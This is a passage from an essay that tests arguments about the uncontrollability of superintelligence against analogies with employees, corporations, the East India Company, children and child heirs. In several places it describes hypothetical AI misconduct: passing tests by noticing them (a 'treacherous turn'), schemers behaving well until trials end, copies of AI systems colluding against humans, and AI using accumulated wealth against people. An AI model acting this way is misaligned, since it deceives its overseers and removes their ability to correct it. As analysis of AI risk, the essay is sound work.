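Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, argue that nearly all the economic models leave out this possibility, because they assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. If the danger is that a superintelligence would do something nobody had thought of, these models exclude it by assumption, so they are no evidence that it is small. Carlier and Davidson searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and asked several specialists, but found only two papers. They add that the results of such models can change completely when the assumptions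 change slightly. Christiano told them that his scenario doesn't require unusually large agency rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary ones and later use their accumulated wealth and influence against us.

Hanson replied in the comments below their post that real employers are unaware of many things their staff could do. He argued that if models that ignore this were failing to explain real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. This is a reasonable defence of the models as descriptions of people. But auditors know most of the tricks that employees use because earlier employees tried them, and there would be no such history for a superintelligence.

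Another reply, Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, objects that Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals that stop agents from abusing their position. Edward V of England is a case very close to Hanson's. He was twelve when he became king in April 1483, and his uncle Richard became Protector of the realm. By the end of June Richard had taken the throne himself, and Edward was never seen after that summer. The case supports Armstrong, because Edward had nobody who could stop his uncle. But one case doesn't refute a claim about averages, and Richard's advantage was his soldiers and allies, not exceptional cleverness.

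Carlier and Davidson agree that most of the models assume enforceable contracts. They think this may be less of a problem than it seems, since people who found they couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems would stop using them. That is true only if people find out in time and can still stop.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same economic ideas to existing language models that act as agents. It argues that AI researchers who describe "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, are renaming behaviour that economists had already defined.

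### How often employees cheat

Employers sometimes fail to control their staff, even with contracts, courts and auditors. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members, who investigate such failures, every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, but some very large cases raised the average to $1,457,000. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anybody detected it.

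Employers learned of 43% of the frauds from tips, nearly three times as many as from the next most common source, and more than half of the tips came from other employees. Neither a clean record nor long service was much assurance against fraud. ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026), an article from an association of security professionals, notes that only 4% of the cases involved someone with a previous conviction for fraud. Fraudsters who had been with their employer for more than ten years caused a median loss of $200,000, compared with $50,000 for those in their first year. The payroll clerk's twenty blameless years are good evidence that she is honest, but her company is right to keep the countersignatures and the annual audit.

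Sanctions were common but far from certain. Employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators and reported 54% of the cases to the authorities, and 72% of those reports led to a conviction or a guilty plea. In 56% of cases the employer recovered none of the money. Owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, more than nine times the median for ordinary employees. Yet 12% of them received no punishment from the organisation, compared with 2% of employees. Their position seems to have let them do more damage and avoid punishment more often.

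These figures have serious limits. Between July and September 2025, ACFE asked examiners to describe the largest fraud each had investigated since January 2024, so the survey probably exaggerates the size of a typical fraud. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use fewer than a quarter of them. It accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible, which excludes every fraud that nobody discovered. The survey also can't be used to estimate what proportion of employees steal, because ACFE didn't count the honest ones.

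In the same report, ACFE estimates that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, but this figure is the examiners' opinion, not a measurement. ACFE multiplies it by the world economy's annual output, which is not the same as revenue, and gets more than $5.5 trillion. Even if the 5% is right, most employers survive the loss and keep hiring people.

### "We could never create a safe human"

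In September 2026, Nate Hagens, host of The Great Simplification, asked Yampolskiy whether controlling AI was a new kind of problem or an extreme version of an old one. Yampolskiy said it was the latter. People have developed morals, ethics and lie detectors, he said, but "we could never create a safe human", because an employee could still steal data and a spouse could still cheat.

He had already conceded this about people in writing, and the fraud figures support it if a safe person is someone who could never betray anyone's trust. He still has to explain why a superintelligence would be more dangerous than the unsafe people who run hospitals and fly aircraft. His immediate answer was that people have roughly equal power and a superintelligence would have far more.

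Yampolskiy had given a different reason in his 2022 paper on controllability. He wrote that at best we can probably tell a perfectly safe system from one that is as safe as an average person doing a similar task, and that society is unlikely to accept mistakes from machines even if they make fewer than people do. This may be a good prediction of public opinion, but it doesn't show that a machine as reliable as a good pharmacist would be out of control.

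The same paper quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who calls the control problem a superintelligence version of the principal-agent problem. He says it arises when the AI has different interests from the person who switches it on, would want more resources than are held by agents no stronger than that person, and has more power than that person. An ordinary employee usually meets the first condition, but she rarely has more power than her employer. None of the three conditions concerns whether anyone can predict what the AI will do, so Gans's explanation of why a superintelligence would be harder to control than an employee doesn't rely on the unpredictability proof.

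### A theorem about trusted experts

A more recent theorem seems to set a limit on trusting any very capable reasoner. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, which appeared at FORC 2026, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". It is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

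Suppose an AI called A examines programs and tries to tell whether they always stop. The proof uses a program called Spoiler, whose input is the text of some program P and a supposed record of A examining P. Spoiler first checks the record. If the record is false, or if A didn't conclude that P always stops, Spoiler stops at once. Otherwise, it runs P on the same input and then gives a different output from P's.

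If A is accurate, Spoiler always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly answered that P always stops. People who trust A can follow this reasoning to prove that Spoiler always stops. But A can't solve the same problem, because it can never give that answer. If it did, someone could give Spoiler the genuine record of that answer together with Spoiler's own text. Spoiler would then have to give an output different from its own output on the same input, which is impossible.

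Retraining A to deal with Spoiler doesn't help, because the new version will have a Spoiler of its own. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for questions with a time limit and for whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. They also relax the accuracy requirement, so that the system only has to give probabilities within 25 percentage points of the truth. Even then, if the system itself always stops, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99% but for which the system must answer "don't know".

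Suppose an engineer called Ruth has colleagues who assume she is never wrong about programs. Strictly, the proof doesn't apply to her. It requires a reasoner that somebody could write out as a program, because Spoiler has to check each step of the record, and nobody can write Ruth out as a program. If that were possible in principle, there would be a Spoiler for her too.

A simpler version replaces the program with the sentence "Ruth will never assert this sentence". If she asserts it, it is false. So if she never says anything false, she will never assert it, which makes it true. Her colleagues, who trust her, can work this out and assert the sentence, but she can't assert it without saying something false. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley used a sentence of this kind against John Lucas, who had argued from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines.

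Ruth is therefore not a human-level reasoner by a definition like Panigrahy and Sharan's, although she is human. The definition requires her to match everybody else on every problem, including problems about what she herself will say, and no individual could do that. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better than machines. They distinguish their result from the arguments of Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, and acknowledge that human reasoning is prone to error and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

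No real expert is accurate in the theorem's sense. Ruth's colleagues trust her because she is nearly always right, and they check her work when a mistake would be serious. The theorem also gives them little reason to fear losing control of an accurate system, because it shows only that such a system must say "don't know" to some questions that other people can answer. Ruth's colleagues can confirm the sentence about her, and she can confirm the ones about them.

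## Companies and governments

Companies and governments are a harder test for the objection than a single employee. A manager can watch, audit and dismiss a clerk, while a shareholder or voter can do much less. Boeing's engineers together know how to build an airliner, which none of them could do alone, and a ministry holds more files than any minister could read. Institutions also outlive their founders. The English East India Company, for example, conquered Bengal long after the merchants who set it up in 1600 had died.

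Institutions are also harder to punish. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm.

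The proofs apply to Boeing at least as well as to a clerk. If a shareholder could predict every decision of its engineers, she could design the airliner herself. In the United States, auditors check the company's accounts, a board inspects the auditors, a government commission oversees the board, Congress oversees the commission, and voters who have never seen the accounts elect Congress. The company can also follow any written procedure, so no algorithm can determine for every procedure whether following it would end with somebody shredding a contract. People still fly on Boeing's aircraft, and they are usually right to, although two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, showed that the checks can fail.

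### Are companies already superhuman?

If companies are superhuman agents, then people already have centuries of experience in controlling such agents. List defends part of this premise, that companies are agents. He defines an agent as something that has beliefs and goals and can act on them. Economists explain what firms do by attributing beliefs and goals to them, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. List argues that if we can't explain an institution's behaviour in any other way, we have a provisional reason to think that it is an agent. He calls such groups special cases of AI systems, with people in place of electronics. But he doesn't call them superhuman, and he describes artificial superintelligence as extremely hypothetical.

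Not everyone accepts that groups are agents. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List's view with an account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. The proves-too-much objection doesn't depend on which view is right, because a badly run ferry company can drown people whether or not the company itself is an agent.

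The novelist Charles Stross (2017) told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are "very old, very slow AIs". He thinks companies bend the law in their favour because every company has to bring in money or go bust. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) also describes corporations as artificial intelligent agents, and considers the risk of a robot takeover very small by comparison.

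Stross's own examples show control both working and failing. In the 1930s, four-wheel brakes were an optional extra on cars. Regulators later required seat belts and crumple zones, and cars became much safer. But regulators need people who understand the industry, and most of those people come from it and may go easy on it. Regulators can also act late. The European rule that websites must warn visitors about cookies, the small files that track them, arrived in 2011, when sites already had other ways of tracking people.

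The denial comes from Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page on a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI. It grants that companies are superhuman at tasks that many people can share, such as designing an airliner, but denies that they are superhuman at tasks that depend on a single line of thought. If a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at Go in 2010, it could have hired a very strong player, but it would not have played far above that player's level. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move.

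A toy model by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, shows why adding people helps so little. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, he supposes that the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and that a team always picks its best idea. By the usual formula, the best of 100 ideas would average about 150 and the best of 1,000 about 165. (Miles gives lower figures, about 125 and 135.) Even with seven billion people, the best idea would average less than 230. The model also overstates how well companies do, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers can't always recognise the best one. When AlphaGo played its famous 37th move against Lee Sedol in 2016, a commentator took it for a mistake, and a committee of Go players would probably have rejected it.

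Speed is another difference. A company can do a lot of work in a month, but it can't react faster than the people in it and usually reacts more slowly. Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of why companies are controllable, since even governments are sometimes quick enough to deal with them. Arbital adds that companies face rivals, governments and trading partners as clever as they are, and that the law can punish directors personally. Most importantly, a company needs its staff to cooperate. A board that decided to kill everyone would need employees to help, and some of those it asked would call the police.

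Arbital and Miles seem right that companies are superhuman at some tasks and not at others. A superintelligence would far outperform people at almost everything, so the history of companies is weaker evidence that people could control one. But this difference doesn't answer the objection to the unpredictability proof, which assumes only that one party is smarter than the other. Boeing outperforms any single person at aircraft design, so the proof applies there, and regulators manage the resulting unpredictability with test flights and inspections. Companies also react slowly and have staff who might go to the police. These are better reasons for treating them differently from a superintelligence, but the proof doesn't use either.

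Some of these limits may also be temporary. Miles deliberately leaves out companies that use AI. The more work a company gives to machines, the faster it can react and the fewer people it has who might refuse an order.

### Elections and Arrow's theorem

Institutions have impossibility theorems of their own, and the best known concerns voting. Suppose three councillors are choosing between a library, a park and a road:

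| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | library | park | road |
| Ben | park | road | library |
| Clara | road | library | park |

Two of the three prefer the library to the park, two prefer the park to the road, and two prefer the road to the library. So whichever the council builds, a majority would have preferred one of the other two.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other way of combining rankings avoids every such difficulty. When there are at least three options, no method can meet all of these conditions:

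- It produces a consistent group ranking, without circles, from every possible set of individual rankings.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

Majority voting on each pair fails the first condition, as the councillors found. Counting only first choices fails the third, because an extra candidate can change which of the other two gets more votes. In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes, while more than 97,000 people voted for Ralph Nader. Gore would probably have won the state, and therefore the presidency, if Nader had not stood.

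Voters can't fully control a government if full control means that it always carries out a collective will that meets Arrow's conditions, because there may be no such will. The political scientist William Riker accepted this conclusion and still defended elections. He thought their purpose was to let voters remove officials, which they can do without agreeing on anything else. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out this everyday control.

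The theorem also allows majority voting to work well in particular cases. Its first condition covers every possible set of rankings, much as the undecidability theorem covers every possible program. Duncan Black had shown in 1948 that there are no circles if the options lie on a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each voter likes a rate less the further it is from her favourite. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other rate. Real voters' preferences don't always fit this pattern, but they often come close.

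List mentions related theorems about groups that vote on facts, which imply that a group may be committed to a view that none of its members holds. Suppose a company's rule is to buy a factory only if it is cheap, safe and legal, and its three directors vote on each point separately. One thinks the factory is cheap and safe but not legal, another thinks it is cheap and legal but not safe, and the third thinks it is safe and legal but not cheap. Each point passes by two votes to one, so the company buys a factory that every director thinks it should not buy. A shareholder who asked each director only whether they wanted the factory would predict the wrong decision. She would predict the right one if she also knew the voting rule and the directors' views on each point.

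### Two partners who share the profit

Another theorem concerns people who work as a team. Two architects own a practice and split its profit equally. Each can work extra hours, and every extra hour earns the practice £200. Each extra hour is more tiring than the last, so working *e* of them costs an architect the equivalent of £10*e*². The tenth hour costs him £190 and the eleventh would cost him £210, so together they would do best if each worked ten.

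But each bears the whole cost of his own extra hour and receives only half of what it earns. An hour is worth £100 to him, so he stops after five. The same thing happens on a larger scale in a practice with ten partners, where each gets only £20 from an hour's extra work:

| Practice | Extra hours each | Extra income | Cost of tiredness | Net gain | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two partners | 5 | £2,000 | £500 | £1,500 | £2,000 |
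| Ten partners | 1 | £2,000 | £100 | £1,900 | £10,000 |

The economist Bengt Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that no other way of dividing the money would solve the problem, as long as the partners share out all of it and can see only the total. Suppose some rule did get both architects to work ten hours. If one of them worked nine instead, he would save himself £190 of tiredness, so his pay would have to fall by at least £190 to deter him. Because nobody can tell which of them slacked, and the rule has to deter both, the other's pay would also have to fall by at least £190. Their total pay would then fall by at least £380, but the practice would have lost only £200, which is impossible if they share out everything it earns. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) gives a general proof that also covers rules under which pay jumps at some level of income.

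The theorem no longer applies if the partners may give some of the money away. They could agree to receive £1,900 each if the extra income reaches £4,000, and nothing if it falls short. An architect who expects his partner to work ten hours will then work ten hours too, because doing so leaves him £900 better off and he would get nothing for working less. An outside owner can keep whatever the partners don't receive. *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, explains that shareholders can be useful in this way even if they never monitor anyone.

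This solution has its own weaknesses. If each architect expects the other to do nothing, both will do nothing, because either would have to work twenty hours to reach the target alone. The owner also gains if the architects fail, since she keeps £3,800 when one of them works an hour too few but only £200 when they reach the target.

It also helps if partners can observe one another's work. Miller (1997) showed that if one partner can observe what at least one other does, and reports on it, the partners can divide everything they produce among themselves and still have reason to put in the best amount of effort. Many law firms and medical practices are partnerships, and their members can usually see who is in the office.

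Under certain conditions, Holmstrom's theorem rules out the best possible result, but it doesn't determine how far short the partners will fall. In this example, two partners get 75% of the possible gain and ten get 19%. Proofs that nobody can fully control a superintelligence likewise don't show whether control would fail slightly or disastrously.

### The East India Company

The British state lost control of the East India Company, with disastrous results, and took 85 years to regain it. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, so a London trading company came to govern more people than lived in Britain. Its employees took presents from Indian rulers and traded on their own account. Bengal suffered a famine in 1769 and 1770, and Warren Hastings, who became its governor in 1772, estimated that a third of the inhabitants had died. Historians dispute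 that figure. Hastings also reported that the Company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine.

Parliament intervened when the Company ran short of money and asked for a loan:

| Year | What Parliament did | What went wrong next, or remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | The Regulating Act gave Bengal a governor-general and a council, set up a Supreme Court in Calcutta, banned officials from taking presents, and made the directors show ministers their letters from India. | The council outvoted the governor-general for years, and the Company's government in Bombay entered a war without Calcutta's approval. |
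| 1784 | The India Act created a Board of Control that could read the Company's papers and change its orders. It also condemned wars of conquest. | Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, conquered large territories anyway. |
| 1813 | It ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India, except in tea. | The Company kept its army and its monopoly of trade with China. |
| 1833 | It made the Company give up trade altogether and govern India on behalf of the Crown. | The directors still chose who got most of the jobs. |
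| 1853 | It opened the civil service to competitive examination and let the Crown appoint some of the directors. | Many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857. |
| 1858 | It transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown. | Indians had no more say over the Crown than over the Company. |

This history supports the objection in one respect. Parliament eventually subdued the Company, which had an army of about 200,000 men early in the nineteenth century, without being able to predict or guarantee what it would do. A letter took about six months to reach Calcutta, so ministers often learned of a war long after it had begun. Parliament corrected the Company when it misbehaved, and revised its own rules when they did not work. In 1786, for example, it let the governor-general overrule his council, after the arrangements of 1773 had failed.

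Someone who fears superintelligence can reply that the corrections came after the harm. The famine preceded the first Act, and Parliament passed the last one only in response to a rebellion. The Company also used its influence to resist correction, campaigning in 1783 against Charles James Fox's bill to put it under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The House of Lords rejected the bill after George III let peers know that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy.

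Parliament was also stronger than the Company, which needed the loan and existed under a charter that Parliament could refuse to renew. The Company's directors lived in London, within reach of the courts. A superintelligence more powerful than any state would not depend on anyone's permission in this way.

The people of Bengal had no such advantage over the Company, and their experience is more worrying than Parliament's. They couldn't vote for its directors or for the MPs who regulated it. Their rulers tried to restrain it by force, and the Company defeated them at Plassey in 1757 and at Buxar in 1764.

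## Children

Parents start with more power over their child than Parliament ever had over the East India Company, and they expect to lose nearly all of it. A two-year-old can't leave the house alone, but at thirty he may be stronger, richer and better educated than his parents, who had to raise him without knowing what he would want by then. Yampolskiy has described the problem of testing an AI in similar terms.

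### Testing something that goes on learning

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he argued that a test can reveal that a system lies but can't rule out that it will lie later. The system may behave well because it has noticed the test. Even if it is honest today, it may change after its release as it learns from other systems and malicious people. "Maybe like a child," he said, it isn't very capable when its developers test it, but it can become much more capable later. He added that many people raised in religious families read new books and turn away from their religion. He called this a treacherous turn in humans, borrowing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI behaving well until it has a reason to stop.

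Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Hanson's paraphrase (*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, 2025), even if we know how training or natural selection formed a mind, we know little about what it will want in other circumstances. For example, nobody could easily have predicted from human evolution that people would like ice cream, or sex with contraception.

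The reasoning applies to any family. Suppose two parents leave a £10 note on the kitchen table to test whether their ten-year-old son is honest, and he brings it to them. By thirty he will be able to do things he couldn't do at ten, such as forge an invoice. He may also care about different things. Or he may have wanted the money and returned it only because he guessed it was a test. The test rules out none of this, so his parents have no guarantee that he will be honest as an adult.

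The parents do have some evidence, because they would have been more worried if their son had pocketed the note. They also keep watching him for years, and they know him fairly well by the time he can do serious damage. The argument from later learning shows that one test is not enough for full control, but not that repeated tests are useless. Parents would be foolish to stop paying attention just because they can't be certain.

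A developer also has options that parents lack. She can stop the training, so that the numbers in the network stay as they were when she tested it, and she can try out thousands of copies of the system in different situations. The argument applies fully only if she lets the system go on changing. But even after training stops, an AI agent that reads documents and keeps notes can come across something new and act on it. Behaviour can also change when character does not. Yampolskiy pointed out that honesty and obedience may be the rational policy for an employee who has a boss, but that a different one may be rational once he becomes the boss.

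### How much parents decide

For children to be good evidence that people can control a learner, parents must influence how their children turn out. Twin studies are one way to test whether they do. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, heredity is the likely reason.

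*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) combined nearly all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012. The 2,748 studies covered 17,804 traits, from height and weight to depression and religious belief. The average correlation was 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins, where 0 means no resemblance and 1 means a perfect match.

The simplest model attributes the likeness of twins to heredity, which accounts for a share *h* of the differences between people, and to the surroundings the twins have in common, which account for a share *c*. Identical twins share all of both, so *h* + *c* = 0.64. Fraternal twins share only half of the heredity, so *h*/2 + *c* = 0.34. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *h*/2 = 0.30, so *h* is 0.60 and *c* is 0.04.

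The original studies had reported different shares:

| Source of differences between people | Calculated from the average correlations | Average of the studies' own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Heredity | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Shared environment | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Remainder | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Polderman and colleagues trace the gap to a choice researchers make in each study. Researchers can't estimate both shared environment and certain complicated effects of genes from twin correlations alone, so they include whichever one their data suggest. This makes heredity look smaller than it is, by up to 10%.

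Danielle Posthuma, who led the project with Polderman, described the result as "fifty-fifty" between genes and environment, according to the news item *Polderman & Posthuma publish largest twin study ever*. But only about a third of the environmental half comes from influences that twins share. The rest comes from whatever makes even identical twins differ, such as an illness or a friend that only one of them has, or measurement error.

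Parents seem to matter more for some of the traits that bear on AI. Shared environment accounted for an estimated 27% of the variation in social values, and the correlations for religion, education and serious childhood misbehaviour also suggested that it had a substantial effect. Upbringing therefore appears to matter more than usual for religion, which is Yampolskiy's example. However, across all traits, the estimates for shared environment fell after adolescence, which would make sense if young adults learn from people other than their parents.

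These shares describe differences between people in the groups that researchers studied, and only about 6% of the studies came from Africa, Asia and South America. The shares also vary with the method. *Heritability of personality*, another meta-analysis, put heredity's share of differences in personality at 0.47 in twin studies but only 0.22 in family and adoption studies. "Shared environment" includes the school and the neighbourhood as well as parenting, but leaves out anything parents do that affects one twin differently from the other.

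More importantly, a twin study can't detect a cause that affects everybody equally. In a town where every family speaks Polish, all the twins grow up speaking Polish, so there are no differences in native language for genes or upbringing to explain. Yet a child needs both a human brain and Polish-speaking adults to learn the language. Similarly, if nearly all parents teach their children not to hit people, that teaching could be essential and still have almost no effect on the study's results.

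The studies are therefore compatible with parents having a great deal of influence, but they suggest that ordinary differences between homes have only a modest effect on most traits. Parents can control a small child by putting him to bed and locking away the matches, but they don't have the same control over what kind of adult he becomes. Most children still grow into adults whom others can live alongside.

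### What upbringing works on

Part of the reason may be that children are already human. In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky criticises the proposal to make an AI kind by giving it loving but occasionally strict parents. He compares it to a scene from a science-fiction programme in which a captain finds a lever that makes an alien ship pass through asteroids, pries it off and takes it to his own ship. The lever is useless without the machinery it controls.

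Yudkowsky's biological example is an animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather. It needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also detect the cold and respond to it. Likewise, a child who becomes kind when treated kindly must have something in him that responds to kindness that way. "Try raising a fish as a Mormon," Yudkowsky suggests. Parents can't get just any result from a human child either. He notes that Soviet indoctrination failed to produce selfless workers, and that many abused children grow up to be decent parents.

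In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son Donald. For nine months they treated the two as similarly as they could, but the results differed because the infants were different. Gua learned to obey many spoken requests but never learned to talk, while Donald began to imitate her sounds.

If this is right, the example of children is less reassuring about AI than it first seems. Parents didn't design the human capacities for affection, shame and loyalty, but they can rely on them because nearly every child has them. That is also why twin studies can't measure how important these capacities are. An AI might behave well throughout its "childhood" without having any of them.

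But Yudkowsky was criticising the idea of raising an AI whose programmers would have to write each of its responses line by line. Modern language models have picked up grammar from an enormous amount of human writing, without a human brain. This is some reason to think training can supply more than he allowed. Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than running on transistors. One critic replied that if you raise a rock in a loving family, "it just sits there", and that an upbringing isn't training until somebody specifies how experiences turn into rewards.

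Both views could be right. A neural network is more teachable than a rock, but learning to write as a kind person would is not the same as being kind. Whether training has given an AI motives like ours depends on the particular AI. The argument from later learning doesn't settle this, because it relies only on the fact that the system keeps learning, which is also true of a ten-year-old boy.

### Hanson's descendants

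Hanson applies the comparison to whole generations. In 2012 he replied to an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that warned of machines that outdo people in science, manufacturing and strategy, and might destroy what people value as a side effect. In his reply, reproduced in the post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”*, he made a proves-too-much objection by quoting their warning with the word "descendants" in place of the machines, to show that the fear doesn't depend on the successors being artificial.

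He reasons that values have always changed, and changed faster when technology and wealth grew faster. If growth speeds up again, people will see more of this change in their lifetimes, and old people will share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. Parents have long tried to pass on their values, but he thinks they have had only "modest success". In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he expects the pace of change to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concludes that even without AI, our descendants would not be "aligned" with us.

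History supports Hanson. Nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, and few ancient Greeks would have chosen a world that neglected their gods. If we must not create any being unless we can guarantee its values, nobody should have children. Hanson calls people who want total control of future values "value totalitarians", and points out that most of us are revolted by parents who brainwash a child so thoroughly that he can't question what they taught him.

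In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, he goes further and calls AIs "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean anything that passes our ways of behaving on to later generations, including culture. He expects our culture to continue in AIs because developers train them to express human tastes for friendship, music, law and so on, and those AIs will help build their successors.

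The obvious reply is that our biological descendants inherit human motives as well as human culture. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases two conversations Hanson had about this. The AI researcher Katja Grace suggested that an AI could have any values, whereas human biology limits what people can value. Hanson answered that anthropology shows how varied human values can be, and that people acquire values much as AIs might, by growing up under pressure to act as if they already had them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said he would be mostly content with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. He thought something about human beings had kept nearly all past civilisations within a range he could accept.

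Anthropologists have found that human values vary a great deal, but they have studied only human societies, so their findings can't establish how far the values of something else might vary. A comment below the 2012 reply makes the related point that people often disagree with their ancestors but don't typically have both the ability and the desire to exterminate them. Few adults have wanted to overpower their elderly parents, although adults have always been able to.

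In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from claiming that companies will train AIs to fit into the human economy to claiming that the AIs will have values like ours. He also doubts that laws against murder and theft would still protect people if AIs held most of the physical power.

Carlsmith has another reply, which accepts Hanson's account of history. He says that if human values would drift without AI until our descendants cared about nothing we would recognise as good, even after long reflection, that would be a reason to take more control over the future, not to be relaxed about AI. The fact that we are glad the Greeks didn't fix our values in advance proves little, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. People who loved cruelty would also be glad that nobody had prevented them from existing. He would rather ask whether the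 Greeks, if they understood our reasons for rejecting slavery, would be glad that we had changed.

Carlsmith doesn't want to fix today's opinions permanently, and he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling future minds. His reply shows that the comparison with descendants can't settle how much control we should want. But Hanson is right that no earlier generation had a guarantee of its descendants' values. Those generations lost control of the culture but mostly still died peacefully, so someone who fears that AI would kill us is asking for much less than a guarantee about values.

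### A child in charge of adults

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) casts people as the child instead of the parents. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has "no trusted adult" to guide her. She must hire somebody to run the company, invest her money and look after her as a parent would, and she can't check references.

Cotra imagines three kinds of applicant. Saints want to help the girl. Sycophants want to please her now, whatever happens later. Schemers want her money and will say anything to get the job. The girl could ask each applicant to explain a plan, but she couldn't tell which was good. She could choose the one who makes the decisions she would make, but a company run on an eight-year-old's judgement would soon fail. Or she could let several applicants take turns in charge and keep the one who gets the best results, but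 a schemer would behave perfectly until the trial was over. If she chooses badly, she may have lost everything by the time she is old enough to realise it.

Cotra offers this as an imperfect analogy, to give readers a feeling for the problem. Unlike the example of parents, it includes a learner who may soon understand more than the people testing it. But real child heirs rarely choose their guardians alone.

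Henry III of England became king at nine, when his father, John, died in October 1216 during a civil war. Prince Louis of France held London, and many of the barons supported him. Henry was too young to judge who would serve him well. John had asked on his deathbed for William Marshal, earl of Pembroke, to take care of the boy, and the loyal barons persuaded Marshal, who was about seventy, to become regent. Marshal's army defeated Louis's supporters at Lincoln in 1217, and Louis went home that autumn.

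Marshal's power was limited. He governed alongside the pope's representative, because John had made the pope his overlord, and he reissued Magna Carta, which restricted royal government. In 1218 a council ruled that nobody could permanently grant the king's lands or rights until Henry came of age. A bad regent might still have wasted Henry's income, but he could not lawfully have given away the inheritance.

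The arrangement was far from perfect. Some barons refused to return royal castles they had held since the war, and in 1224 the government had to besiege Bedford Castle for eight weeks. Hubert de Burgh, who came to dominate the government after Marshal's death, grew rich and became an earl. But Henry took full power in 1227, at nineteen, and dismissed Hubert five years later.

Henry kept his throne because adults and the law protected him, and his own judgement hardly mattered. A ruler evidently doesn't have to be as capable as the people who govern for him. But the law was not enough by itself, since Edward V also had a lawful claim and his uncle Richard still took his throne. Richard had first imprisoned or executed the men most likely to defend the boy. Henry's protectors, by contrast, had their own soldiers and reasons to watch one another.

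Cotra's eight-year-old heir would be much safer if a court could appoint separate people to manage her money and her upbringing, and dismiss them if they stole. But in the analogy all humans are eight-year-olds, including the members of any court, and the only adults are AI systems. Cotra reports that optimists hope to reward some AIs for exposing the misconduct of others, while pessimists expect scheming AIs to cooperate once they are together stronger than humans.

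A commenter on Carlsmith's essay sides with the optimists. He observes that clever people could in principle unite against everyone else, but don't, because they have different interests and anyone who proposes a plot may confide in the wrong person. He thinks the same would hold for AIs, even for copies of a single model. His argument seems weakest for copies. Each of Henry's barons had his own lands and heirs to protect, and would have lost something if another baron had seized the crown, whereas identical copies of an AI might have no such conflicting interests.

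## Whether superintelligence differs in degree or in kind

Proofs of uncontrollability don't depend on most of the differences between superintelligence and the parallel cases. Identical copies of an AI might conspire more easily than barons do, which would be a good reason to fear them, but no proof relies on it. Nor does any proof rely on the fact that companies react slowly and need their staff to cooperate, or that children are born with human feelings. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, instead relies on a premise that applies only to superintelligence.

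### The fungus and the ant

Rudnick claims that human control of a superintelligence is logically impossible, which means that it could not happen in any possible world, however skilled the engineers. Shortened, his argument runs like this:

1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
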